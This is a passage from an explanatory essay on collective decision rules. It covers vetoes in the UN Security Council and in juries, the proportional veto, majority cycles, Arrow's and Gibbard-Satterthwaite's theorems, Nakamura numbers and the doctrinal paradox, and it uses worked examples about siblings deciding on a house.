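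Suppose the siblings spend £5,000 a year on repairs, and Ana, Ben and Carla must all agree to any change in the budget. Ana wants to spend £1,000, Ben £2,000 and Carla £4,000, and each prefers whichever budget is closer to their own figure. Carla will accept anything between £3,000 and £5,000, and Ana and Ben will too, so the three can agree on a cut even though each has a veto.

If the budget is £3,000, they can't change it, because Ana and Ben want less and Carla wants more. Any budget from £1,000 to £4,000 is stable, since every change makes either Ana or Carla worse off. Ben's veto doesn't affect this range because his figure lies between theirs. If Dev joins with a veto and would like to spend £6,000, the stable range extends to £6,000 and the cut from £5,000 is no longer possible.

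The Security Council's history fits this account. The same five countries have had vetoes throughout, apart from changes in who represents China and Russia, but the number of blocked drafts has varied greatly. Security Council Report counts only 10 in the 1990s, when relations among the five were unusually good, and 37 between 2015 and 2024. China's veto has recently resembled Ben's. China has vetoed 18 proposals since the start of 2007, all jointly with Russia, so all of them would have failed even without China's veto. One of the most recent was an American draft on monitoring sanctions against Iran, which failed in September 2026 despite eleven votes in favour (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*).

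Tsebelis treats stability as neither good nor bad in itself. A government with many veto players can make promises that investors and allies will believe, because a successor can't easily break them, but it also can't easily respond to a crisis. When there are three or more options, vetoes can also stop majorities from replacing one with another in an endless cycle.

### Unanimous juries

A veto can also change how people vote. Many criminal courts require a unanimous jury to convict, so each juror has a veto over conviction. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that this rule can make innocent defendants more likely to be convicted, although it ought to protect them.

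In their model, each juror has one private piece of evidence. Suppose that evidence points to the correct verdict with probability 0.7, guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, and jurors consider the two kinds of mistake equally bad. If all six jurors vote according to their evidence, an innocent defendant is convicted with probability 0.3⁶, less than one in a thousand.

But a juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other five all vote guilty. If those five followed their evidence and hers points to innocence, there are five pieces of evidence for guilt and one against, which makes the odds of guilt (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. She should therefore vote guilty despite her own evidence.

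If every juror did this, the votes would carry no information, so the model settles somewhere in between. Let *s* be the probability that a juror votes guilty after seeing evidence of innocence. She then votes guilty with probability 0.7 + 0.3*s* if the defendant is guilty and 0.3 + 0.7*s* if he is innocent. In a jury of *n*, voting either way is equally good for her when

0.3(0.7 + 0.3*s*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7(0.3 + 0.7*s*)ⁿ⁻¹.

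With six jurors, *s* is about 0.65, and the probability that all six vote to convict an innocent defendant is (0.3 + 0.7*s*)⁶, or about 18.6%. The table gives the chance of a wrongful conviction for three jury sizes.

| Jurors | Unanimity, each votes by own evidence | Unanimity, strategic voting | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 14.1% | 21.6% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| 12 | Under 0.001% | 20.7% | 3.9% |

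In a jury of three, unanimity still protects the innocent better than majority rule. In larger juries it does worse, and the chance of a wrongful conviction rises towards about 23% instead of falling to zero.

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the idea in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Each subject privately saw one ball from a jar, then had to help guess which of two jars it was. The groups had three or six members and decided by majority or unanimity, and some took a straw vote first. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own ball pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. Yet the groups made fewer wrongful "convictions" under unanimity than under majority rule.

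The two findings are compatible. The prediction for a large jury depends on everyone reasoning alike and trusting the others to do so. Under a unanimity rule, one person can cause an acquittal by making a mistake or sticking to the evidence, and a group of six is likely to contain such a person. Guarnaschelli and her colleagues could explain the results from groups that took no straw vote with a model in which people reason strategically but make errors.

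Real juries also discuss the evidence, so jurors don't have to guess from the others' votes what they know. The model also assumes that a split jury acquits, but in many courts the prosecutor can try the case again. The experiment gives reason to doubt that requiring unanimity endangers innocent people in practice. The theory still shows that a body's votes under one rule are poor evidence of how it would have voted under another.

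### Supermajorities and other limits

A group can keep some of the protection of a veto without giving every member a veto. If a proposal needs *q* yeses from *n* members, any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block it together. A single member can block it only when *q* equals *n*. In a body of five, the power to act is 16/32 when three yeses are enough, 6/32 when four are needed and 1/32 when all five are.

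The last step, to unanimity, reduces the power to act by the largest factor. Only one set of members wins under unanimity. If the rule allows one dissenter, *n* more sets win, which multiplies the power to act by *n* + 1. The assembly of 150 whose members each object 1% of the time would pass 56% of proposals if it could ignore a single objection, up from 22%. A foreign government would also have to bribe two members instead of one to block a proposal.

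In a large body, a supermajority requirement can block proposals as effectively as a veto or hardly matter, depending on how much the members agree. A proposal that needs 67 of 100 votes passes less than once in 2,000 attempts if each member supports it with probability 0.5, but about 97% of the time if that probability is 0.75.

The Security Council also has a collective veto of this kind. A draft needs nine yes votes, so any seven members can stop it without voting no. The Russian draft on Western Sahara failed that way, and no permanent member needed to use its veto.

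Other limits weaken the veto but leave it with one person or body. Two-thirds of each house of the US Congress can override a president's veto. The British House of Lords could once reject any bill, but since 1911 it has only been able to delay most of them. The UN Charter requires a country to abstain from some votes on disputes it is party to, though the Security Council has applied this rule inconsistently. Since 1950 the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has claimed the right to take up matters when the Council is deadlocked, but it cannot issue binding orders in the Council's place.

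A group can also make the veto embarrassing to use. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto, unless it is already meeting in emergency session on the subject. In 2024 vetoes still blocked seven drafts, the most since 1986. The debates may have discouraged other vetoes, but they don't deter a country that cares enough about the outcome. Stronger limits would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

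### The proportional veto

Unlimited vetoes are especially awkward when a body must choose one of several options. The Security Council recommends the UN's Secretary-General, and any of its five permanent members can rule a candidate out, so the five could rule out every candidate. The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026) describes a November 2026 straw poll in which two permanent members opposed Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica and one opposed Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates.

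The economist Hervé Moulin suggested rationing vetoes. Under his proportional veto, published in 1981, a share of the voters can exclude the same share of the options, rounded so that something is always left. If *n* members choose among *m* options, any *k* members can together exclude

⌈*mk*/*n*⌉ − 1

of them. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number", so this is the largest whole number below *mk*/*n*.

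With four members and five options, one member can exclude one option, because 5/4 rounds up to 2 and the limit is one less than that. Two members can exclude two, three can exclude three, and all four can exclude four. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) shows that *k* members can exclude exactly *k* options whenever there is one more option than members.

Suppose the siblings have five plans for the house. They can sell it now, wait a year, let it to tenants, share it for holidays or divide it into flats.

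| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sell | Wait | Let | Flats | Share |
| Ben | Sell | Let | Wait | Share | Flats |
| Carla | Share | Let | Flats | Wait | Sell |
| Dev | Sell | Let | Flats | Share | Wait |

Three of the four siblings want to sell the house, but each sibling can veto one of the five plans. Carla can veto the sale, and the others can veto sharing, flats and waiting, so the siblings rent out the house. Ana, Ben and Dev can't force a sale because they would have to veto the other four plans, and they have only three vetoes.

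In general, a group can block an option if all its members prefer every option in some set to it and the group has enough vetoes to exclude everything outside that set. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that the core is never empty.

If the siblings take turns, each excluding the plan they like least among those remaining, no group can block the one plan left at the end. To block it, a group of *k* siblings would all have to prefer at least 5 − *k* other plans to it. None of them would have excluded any of those plans, because the last plan was always available and they liked it less. The other 4 − *k* siblings would therefore have had to exclude at least 5 − *k* plans with only 4 − *k* vetoes, which is impossible.

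A similar procedure works for any number of members and options. It uses veto tokens small enough to be shared out evenly. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) reports that the procedure always selects an option in the core, can select any option in the core, and runs quickly on a computer.

The members of a group must all prefer the same options to the one they veto, because otherwise vetoes can exclude every option. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a stronger veto, under which each member must prefer enough options to the vetoed one, but these options can differ between members. Suppose one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. The first can exclude c and the second can exclude a. The first also prefers a to b, and the second prefers c to b, so together they can exclude b, which leaves no options.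 Under Moulin's definition, b survives because no option is better than b for both voters.

The proportional veto has a practical weakness: the result depends on how someone lists the options. Suppose a second buyer offers the same price. The siblings now have six options, and Ana, Ben and Dev can exclude four, everything except the two sales. Carla can still exclude only one, so the majority gets its sale although nobody's opinion has changed. A group that adopts the rule should therefore also agree on what counts as a separate option.

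Many people would also object to the first result, in which three siblings out of four lost to one. *k*-ApprovalVeto, a family of rules by Fatih Erdem Kızılkaya and David Kempe, lets a group choose how strong vetoes are. At one extreme, each option starts with a point for every member who ranks it first, and each veto removes one point instead of excluding the option. Selling starts with three points and sharing with one. Carla's veto takes a point from selling, another sibling's veto takes sharing's only point, and selling wins. At the other extreme, every option starts with the same number of points and the rule chooses from Moulin's core. According to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), which discusses this family, researchers have applied the proportional veto to choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

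The formula gives a single member no protection when there are few options, because one of *n* members can exclude an option only if there are more than *n* options. With two options, it gives one exclusion to any group of more than half the members and none to any other group. This is majority rule, including the possibility of ties. Carla therefore has no veto when the only question is whether to accept the buyer's offer.

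## Choosing among three or more options

Majority rule always gives three siblings an answer to a yes-or-no question if they all vote, but it may not when there is a third option. Suppose they must choose between selling the house now, renting it out and waiting a year.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sell | Let | Wait |
| Ben | Let | Wait | Sell |
| Carla | Wait | Sell | Let |

Ana and Carla prefer selling to letting, Ana and Ben prefer letting to waiting, and Ben and Carla prefer waiting to selling. This is a majority cycle, a paradox Condorcet published in 1785. Hobbes's cancellation works for each pair of plans, but the three results cannot be combined into a consistent ranking. Whichever plan the siblings choose, two of them prefer the same alternative. There is therefore no "voice of the greater number", even though the number of voters is odd and nobody has abstained.

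If the siblings vote on two plans and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. For example, selling beats letting but then loses to waiting. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

No fair tie-break helps either. Feys points out that the options in such a cycle are symmetric, since rotating their names leaves the same three ballots.

Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a cycle rises towards 8.8% as the number of voters grows, whereas the chance of a two-option tie falls towards zero. Real opinions are rarely so evenly spread. Xia shows that when voters lean in particular directions and each vote also has some independent randomness, the chance of a cycle either shrinks exponentially with the number of voters or does not approach zero,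 depending on which leanings are possible.

### Plurality, pairwise majority and Borda

Even without a cycle, reasonable voting rules can produce different winners. Suppose three of five voters rank the options a, b, c and the other two rank them b, c, a.

Plurality counts first-place votes, so a wins by three to two. Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time, and a wins again, beating both b and c by three to two. An option that beats every other option in pairwise comparisons is a Condorcet winner.

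The Borda rule, named after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option one point for each option below it on each ballot. With three options, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. Option a gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, b gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and c gets 2, so the rule chooses b.

Both results are defensible. A majority prefers a to b, but two of the five voters rank a last, while nobody ranks b last. The trouble with Borda is that c affects the result even though everyone prefers b to c. If the two voters in the minority ranked the options b, a, c instead, a would beat b by eight points to seven, even though nobody had changed their preference between a and b.

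Plurality has the opposite weakness, because it counts only first choices. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, illustrates this with a trial in the Roman Senate. A consul had died, possibly killed by his freedmen, and the senators had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute them. In Grossi's version, 102 senators prefer acquittal, then banishment, then execution; 101 prefer banishment, then acquittal, then execution; and 100 prefer execution, then banishment, then acquittal.

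The Senate would normally have voted first on whether to acquit. That motion would have failed, and the Senate would then have chosen between banishment and execution. Pliny, who was presiding and favoured acquittal, asked for a single vote on all three options. Acquittal would have won that vote with about a third of the votes if every senator had voted for his first choice, even though senators preferred banishment to acquittal by 201 to 102. But the senators who wanted an execution voted for banishment, so banishment won.

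### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options and a finite number of members, no rule that turns every profile of rankings into a coherent ranking for the group meets all the conditions below.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings the members submit | Pairwise majority, used only when the ballots produce no cycle |
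| Coherent ranking | The group can compare any two options, and its ranking is transitive | Pairwise majority on all profiles |
| Pareto | If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group | The same fixed ranking every time |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how members rank x and y | Borda |
| No dictator | Nobody's strict preferences always become the group's | Copy Ana's ranking |

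A ranking is transitive if x is at least as high as z whenever x is at least as high as y and y is at least as high as z.

The usual proof, which Grossi sets out in full, uses decisive sets of members. A set is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the others think. The Pareto condition makes the set of all members decisive. The proof shows that any decisive set of two or more people contains a smaller decisive set. For simplicity, we assume here that members never rank two options equally.

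We first need to show that if a set of people gets its way once against everyone else, it always does. Suppose everyone in a set *C* ranks x above y, everyone else ranks y above x, and the group ranks x above y. By independence, the group must rank x above y whenever people divide this way over x and y. Now suppose everyone in *C* ranks x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z.

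The group still ranks x above y, and it ranks y above z because everybody does, so by transitivity it ranks x above z. The members outside *C* could have ranked x and z either way, and by independence no other comparison matters, so *C* can impose x over z. Similar arguments cover every other pair, so *C* is decisive.

Next, divide a decisive set into two parts and give the members these rankings:

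| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One part of the decisive set | x, y, z |
| The other part | y, z, x |
| Everyone else, if there is anyone else | z, x, y |

This is Condorcet's cycle again. Everyone in the decisive set ranks y above z, so the group does too. If the group also ranks y above x, it agrees with only the part of the set that ranks y first, so that part is decisive. Otherwise the group ranks x at least as high as y, and therefore above z. Only the part that ranks x first agrees with that, so that part is decisive. In both cases a smaller set is decisive, and repeating the argument leaves a single person, who is the dictator.

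*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) makes the connection with cycles even more direct by showing that if a rule meets the other conditions but has no dictator, some profile produces a cycle in the group's preferences.

Hobbes's monarch, who cannot disagree with himself, meets every condition except the last. This partly supports Hobbes's view that one man is more consistent than an assembly. It is a weak argument for monarchy, though, because a group can give up one of the other conditions instead.

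### Voting against one's own preferences

Arrow's theorem takes the rankings as given, but members may have reasons to misreport them. Suppose the siblings use plurality and have agreed to settle ties in the order sell, let, wait. Their true preferences are now these:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sell | Let | Wait |
| Ben | Let | Sell | Wait |
| Carla | Wait | Let | Sell |

If all three vote sincerely, each plan gets one vote and the tie-break selects selling, which Carla likes least. If she votes for letting instead, it wins two to one and she gets her second choice. To do this, she needs only to guess how the other two will vote. This example adapts one of Grossi's.

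Allan Gibbard, a philosopher, and Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, independently proved in the 1970s that this problem affects almost every rule. Their theorem says that a resolute rule has a dictator if at least three options can win, members may hold any ranking, and nobody can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. The proof Grossi gives uses the members who can block an option in the same way that the proof of Arrow's theorem uses decisive sets, and it narrows them to one person with the same cyclic profile.

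The theorem doesn't apply to majority rule on two options, where voting for an option a voter dislikes can only help it win. It also doesn't cover rules that use chance. If the siblings draw one ballot at random and follow it, nobody can gain by lying, although an option that only one person wants may win.

The theorem does not show that manipulation is always harmful. Carla's false vote produced letting, which a majority prefers to each of the other plans. But a representative can no longer assume that votes show what members really prefer, and members may spend their time guessing one another's tactics instead of discussing the house. According to Grossi, the French Academy of Sciences tried Borda's rule and dropped it because it was so easy to manipulate. Borda replied that his scheme was "intended for only honest men".

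Some rules are harder to manipulate than others. Under plurality and Borda, a voter who knows the other ballots can use a simple procedure to find out whether a false ballot can make a given option win. Under rules that eliminate options in several rounds, this can be very hard to compute when there are many options. That difficulty protects large elections more than small groups such as three siblings, who can check every possible ballot by hand.

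### Options on a line

Cycles cannot occur if an odd number of members have single-peaked preferences along the same line. The siblings' preferences on the repair budget are single-peaked because each has a favourite figure (£1,000 for Ana, £2,000 for Ben and £4,000 for Carla) and likes a budget less the further it is above or below that figure.

Ben's £2,000 is the median, with one sibling on each side. Ana and Ben would oppose any larger budget, and Ben and Carla would oppose any smaller one. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that the median favourite of an odd number of voters is always a Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked.

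Choosing the median also gives nobody a reason to lie. If Carla says she wants £10,000, the median is still £2,000. She can move it only by naming a figure below £2,000, which would make the result worse for her. This does not contradict the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that members may rank the options in any order.

If Dev joins and wants £6,000, there are two medians, £2,000 and £4,000. Ana and Ben prefer the lower one, and Carla and Dev prefer the higher one, so a vote between these budgets ties. No budget can win a majority against either median or any amount between them.

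The siblings could average the two middle figures and spend £3,000, but then Carla, who wants £4,000, could claim to want £6,000. The two middle figures would become £2,000 and £6,000, which average £4,000. If the siblings always take the lower median instead, nobody can gain by exaggerating. This works like adding a fifth voter who always wants to spend nothing, so the rule avoids manipulation by favouring smaller budgets.

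An even number of voters also makes it harder to rank all the options. Suppose one voter ranks three options in the order a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Both rankings are single-peaked along the line a, b, c. Option a ties with both b and c, yet both voters prefer b to c. Strict majority preference is therefore transitive in this example, but the relation of being tied is not.

There may be no single scale on which to order three plans for a house. If there were, nobody would rank the middle plan last, but in the siblings' cycle each plan is someone's last choice. Grossi notes that discussion can sometimes lead people to order the options on the same scale, but a group can't rely on this. Holliday and Kelley (2021) point out in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* that a constitution cannot reasonably reject all the votes and announce no result just because the ballots fail some mathematical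 condition.

### Letting other options matter

Most practical voting rules give up independence instead. Holliday and Kelley argue that independence contains a sensible idea but takes it too far. They compare a cycle like the siblings' with another profile, in which two voters rank the options a, b, c and one ranks them b, a, c. In both profiles, two voters prefer a to b and one prefers b to a. The group can reasonably rank a above b in the second profile, but it has no reason to do so in a perfectly symmetric cycle.

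They therefore separate one option's advantage over another from the standard that advantage must exceed. The advantage, such as the winning margin, depends only on how voters rank those two options. The standard can depend on the rest of the ballots, and may be higher when the two options belong to a cycle. A group can then rank a above b for one set of ballots but not for another, even if the margin is the same in both.

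Margins can settle many cycles. Grossi takes an example from the economist Peyton Young with 60 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 23 | a, b, c |
| 17 | b, c, a |
| 2 | b, a, c |
| 10 | c, a, b |
| 8 | c, b, a |

Option a beats b by 33 to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25. The ranked pairs rule accepts these victories from the largest margin to the smallest, but skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts b over c, then c over a, and skips a over b, so b wins.

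The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that voters disagree with least, counting one disagreement each time a voter orders a pair of options differently. Here that ranking is b, c, a, with 18 + 25 + 33 = 76 disagreements, so b wins again. If the votes are judgments about a correct ranking, and each comparison is independently right with the same probability above one half, this ranking is also the most likely to be correct. Borda chooses b too, with 69 points to 58 for a and 53 for c.

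Plurality chooses a, which has 23 first places. The single transferable vote, called instant-runoff voting when it chooses one winner, also chooses a. It eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers each of that option's ballots to the highest remaining option on the ballot. Here it eliminates c, and a then beats b by 33 to 27.

None of these rules needs a coin toss in this example, but the group must choose a rule before it knows the votes. Otherwise, the supporters of a and b will each propose the rule that suits them. All of these rules are also open to tactical voting. They avoid Arrow's theorem by giving up independence, but the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem still applies to them.

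### How vetoes return

Another possibility is to ask for less coherence by no longer requiring "level with" to be transitive, as the example with two voters suggests. Strict preference would still be transitive, so if the group ranks x above y and y above z, it must rank x above z.

In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, Gibbard (2014) proves that this leads to what he calls a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the Polish veto. If a rule meets Arrow's other requirements on rankings, it has a unique oligarchy, a set of members who can impose any preference they all share. If even one of them prefers x to y, the group cannot rank y above x.

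Allan Gibbard began his work on the problem with a paper for a seminar that Arrow, John Rawls and Amartya Sen taught at Harvard in 1968–69 (Weymark, *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*, 2014). In that paper, published in 2014 as *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard calls such an oligarchy "vastly unsatisfactory".

The proof of Arrow's theorem no longer reduces every decisive set to one person, because it relied on x being above z whenever x is level with y and y is above z. But the overlap of two decisive sets is still decisive. To see this, suppose people who are in both sets rank three options x, y, z, from best to worst. Those only in the first set rank them z, x, y, those only in the second rank them y, z, x, and everyone else ranks them z, y, x.

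Suppose one decisive set prefers x to y and another prefers y to z, while everyone outside their overlap prefers z to x. The group must rank x above y and y above z, so it ranks x above z. Only the members in both sets want that, so they are decisive. If no one belonged to both sets, everyone would prefer z to x and the group would have to agree, so the overlap can't be empty. The members who belong to every decisive set therefore form a decisive set themselves, called the oligarchy.

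Each member of the oligarchy has a veto. Suppose Ana is a member and prefers x to y. If the group ranked y above x, the people who preferred y would form a decisive set without her, which is impossible because she belongs to every decisive set.

An oligarchy with one member is a dictatorship. If the rule is anonymous, the oligarchy must include everyone, so everyone has a veto. Three siblings who insist on equality and on Gibbard's conditions therefore end up with the kind of council that Hobbes said was not a representative. In their cycle, they disagree about every pair of plans, so all three plans tie.

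An even weaker requirement is that strict preferences never form a cycle. Holliday and Kelley report a 1977 theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb about rules that meet this requirement, satisfy independence, treat options alike and never penalise an option for gaining support. If there are at least as many options as members, at least one member has a veto. With fewer options, groups of members still have vetoes, but a single member might not.

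### Nakamura's theorem

In 1979 the economist Kenjiro Nakamura worked out how many options a group can choose among without cycles, if option x beats option y whenever every member of some winning coalition prefers x to y. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2008) defines the Nakamura number as the size of the smallest collection of winning coalitions that have no member in common. If someone has a veto, that person belongs to every winning coalition, so no such collection exists and the number is infinite.

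By Nakamura's theorem, a finite group is guaranteed to have an unbeaten option, whatever its members prefer, exactly when there are fewer options than the Nakamura number. Under the same condition, the group's preferences never cycle.

Part of the proof shows why a cycle needs at least as many options as the Nakamura number. A cycle over *m* options needs *m* victories, each backed by a winning coalition. If *m* is below the Nakamura number, those coalitions share a member. That person would have to prefer each option in the cycle to the next, all the way round, which is impossible if their preferences are coherent.

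With three siblings and majority rule, the smallest winning coalitions are the three pairs. Any two pairs share a member, but no sibling belongs to all three. The Nakamura number is therefore 3, so majority rule is guaranteed to avoid cycles only when the siblings choose between two options.

With four siblings, the smallest winning coalitions are the four trios. Each leaves out one person, so any three trios have one member in common, but all four have none. The Nakamura number is therefore 4, which means four siblings cannot produce a majority cycle over three options. They can produce one over four options if Ana ranks them a, b, c, d; Ben ranks them b, c, d, a; Carla ranks them c, d, a, b; and Dev ranks them d, a, b, c. Each option then beats the next by three votes to one, and d beats a by the same margin.

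In general, if a proposal needs *q* yeses from *n* members, and *q* is more than half of *n* but less than *n*, the number is

⌈*n*/(*n* − *q*)⌉.

Each of the smallest winning coalitions leaves out *n* − *q* people. The formula gives the smallest number of these coalitions needed for every person to be left out of at least one.

| Body | Nakamura number | Options it can always handle |
|---|---|---|
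| Two members, both must agree | Infinite | Any finite number |
| Three members, majority | 3 | 2 |
| Four members, majority | 4 | 3 |
| Five or more members, majority | 3 | 2 |
| Five members, four yeses needed | 5 | 4 |
| UN Security Council | Infinite | Any finite number |

A council of four thus has an advantage over a council of three, although Hobbes thought even-numbered councils unprofitable. If Dev joins the siblings in their original cycle and ranks the plans as Ana does, selling beats letting by three to one, letting beats waiting by three to one, and selling ties with waiting. The tie breaks the cycle and leaves selling unbeaten. This advantage disappears in larger councils, since majority rule has the same Nakamura number with six members as with five.

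The connection between ties and cycles holds more generally. Suppose a body can always decide a yes-or-no question, meaning that whenever one side lacks the votes to win, the other has them. Kumabe and Mihara show that a finite body of this kind can always choose among three options only if it has a dictator.

To see why, suppose the overlap of two winning coalitions is not itself winning. Everyone outside the overlap must then form a winning coalition. These three winning coalitions have no member in common, so the Nakamura number is at most 3. To avoid this, the overlap of any two winning coalitions must also win. The overlap of all winning coalitions then wins too, and each of its members has a veto. If two people had vetoes, neither side would win when they disagreed, so this overlap can contain only one person, who decides everything. A representative without a dictator must therefore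 risk being unable to decide between two options or cycling among three.

Requiring a supermajority reduces the risk of cycles but makes it harder for the group to act. To rule out cycles over *m* options, a group must require more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of its members to agree, which means more than two-thirds for three options and more than 90% for ten. Holliday and Kelley consider such thresholds impractical for many elections because most comparisons would end without a winner.

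### Ties in a count with several rounds

A rule for many options can tie in the middle of a count, where the tie-break may affect the result in ways that are hard to see. Suppose seven voters use the single transferable vote:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | b | a |

Options b and c tie for the fewest first places, and the tie-break between them decides the winner. If the count eliminates b, its two ballots go to c, which beats a by four to three. If the count eliminates c, its two ballots go to b, which beats a by the same margin.

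A fixed order can break the tie immediately. If the rule eliminates the tied option that comes later in the alphabet, c goes out and b wins. The result is easy to check, but the rule favours some names over others. Drawing lots treats b and c alike, but either could then win on the same ballots.

A more informative method is to follow every possible tie-break to the end and list all the options that could win. Computer scientists call this parallel-universes tie-breaking. In the example, the list contains b and c but not a, even though a has the most first places. *Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018) notes that such ties occur in real votes and defends publishing the full list so that people can see who else could have won.

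Ranked pairs also requires care with ties, because two victories can have equal margins. In the siblings' original cycle, every margin is one vote. The rule keeps the first two victories processed and skips the last, so the order determines whether selling, letting or waiting wins.

Following every path can take a lot of work, because ten options that could be eliminated in any order would have more than 3.6 million possible orders. With a fixed tie-breaking order, a computer can find the winner quickly under both rules, as *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) explains. Without a fixed order, finding all the possible winners is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. In *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking*, Wang, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) developed searches that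 abandon a path when it can't add a new winner and try the most promising paths first.

A complete list can still contain several names, so the group may need another way to choose among them. In the seven-voter example, five voters rank b above c, which is a reason to choose b. Drawing lots at the end would give b and c equal chances despite that preference.

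## Keeping decisions consistent across linked questions

The voting rules described so far answer one question at a time, but a representative has to answer many, and some answers limit others. Hobbes's artificial person can't act as one person if it accepts two statements and denies what follows from them. A group that votes on each question separately can do this even when every member reasons perfectly.

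### Three judges and a contract

In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) consider three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and he broke it (*q*).

| | *p*: valid contract | *q*: breach | *p* and *q*: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
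| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant is liable if the court votes separately on the contract and the breach and then draws the conclusion, but not if it counts each judge's overall verdict. Legal scholars call this conflict between the two methods the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit's term "discursive dilemma" covers the wider problem that majority answers can contradict each other, whether or not some of them are labelled as premises. Mongin (2012) insists on distinguishing the two in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*.

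The contradiction arises because the majorities consist of different people. Judges 1 and 2 form the majority on the contract, and judges 1 and 3 form the majority on the breach. Any two majorities share at least one member, but the members they share may be a minority of the group.

If each judge is equally likely to say yes or no to *p* and to *q*, independently, a three-judge court contradicts itself in 6 of 64 profiles, or 9.4%. The figure rises to 14.6% for a court of five and approaches 25% as an odd-numbered court grows.

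With three premises, each premise can win a majority even when nobody accepts the conclusion. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who own a company and may give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, but all three workers oppose giving up the pay rise.

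### The List-Pettit theorem

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group of two or more people must judge at least *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the negation of each. No rule for combining their judgments meets all six conditions below.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule for three judges that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for any answers, as long as each member's own answers are logically in order | Separate majority votes, used only when the results fit together |
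| Anonymity | It makes no difference who gave which answers | Copy judge 1 |
| Systematicity | The group's answer on a statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and in the same way for every statement | Vote on *p* and *q*, then deduce the rest |
| Completeness | The group accepts each statement or its negation | Accept only what all three judges accept |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a statement and its negation | Accept every statement |
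| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts | Separate majority votes |

The proof uses anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that only the number of supporters matters, so two statements with equally many supporters must get the same answer. Suppose the number of members is even, and half accept "*p* and *q*" while the other half accept its negation. The group must then accept both or neither, which breaks consistency or completeness.

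If the number is odd, the group can consist of the three judges plus any further members in pairs, one who accepts both *p* and *q* and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to *p*, one to *q* and one to "not both", so these three statements always have equal support. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none of them, completeness makes it accept "*p* and *q*" while rejecting *p*, which is also a contradiction. No vote ties when the number is odd, so the theorem is not only about ties.

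Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt, because a court might have good reason to treat liability differently from the existence of a contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that drops this condition. It requires only that the group's answer to each question depend on the votes on that question, and that the group follow its members when they are unanimous. If the questions are linked closely enough, only a dictatorship meets both requirements and gives complete and consistent answers. Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows as a special case.

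The encyclopedia gives *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*" as an example of questions linked closely enough, but a unanimity rule is a counterexample. Under this rule, the court says yes to a question if all three judges do, and no otherwise. It then says yes to both *p* and *q* exactly when it says yes to "*p* and *q*", so it never contradicts itself. No judge is a dictator, though each can veto any yes. This solution fails if the judges can also disagree about the legal doctrine that links the questions.

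### Premises first or conclusion first

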